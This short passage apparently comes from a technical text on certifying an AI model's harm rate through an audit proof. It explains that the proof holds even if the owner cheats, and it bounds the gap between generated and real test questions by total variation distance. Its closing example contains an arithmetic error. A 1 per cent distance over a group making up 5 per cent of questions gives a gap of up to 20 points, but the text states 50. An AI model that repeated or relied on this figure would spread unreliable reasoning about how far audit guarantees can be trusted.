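A successful proof establishes the claimed rate with high probability, even if the owner tries to cheat, but only for the model the owner fixed beforehand and the questions the auditor's source produces. If generated questions differ from real ones by at most τ in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that the two sources give to any set of questions), the overall harm rate can differ by at most τ. The limit is much weaker for small groups. If τ is 1 per cent and a group accounts for 5 per cent of the generated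 questions, the harm rate among real users in that group could be up to 50 percentage points from the certified rate.
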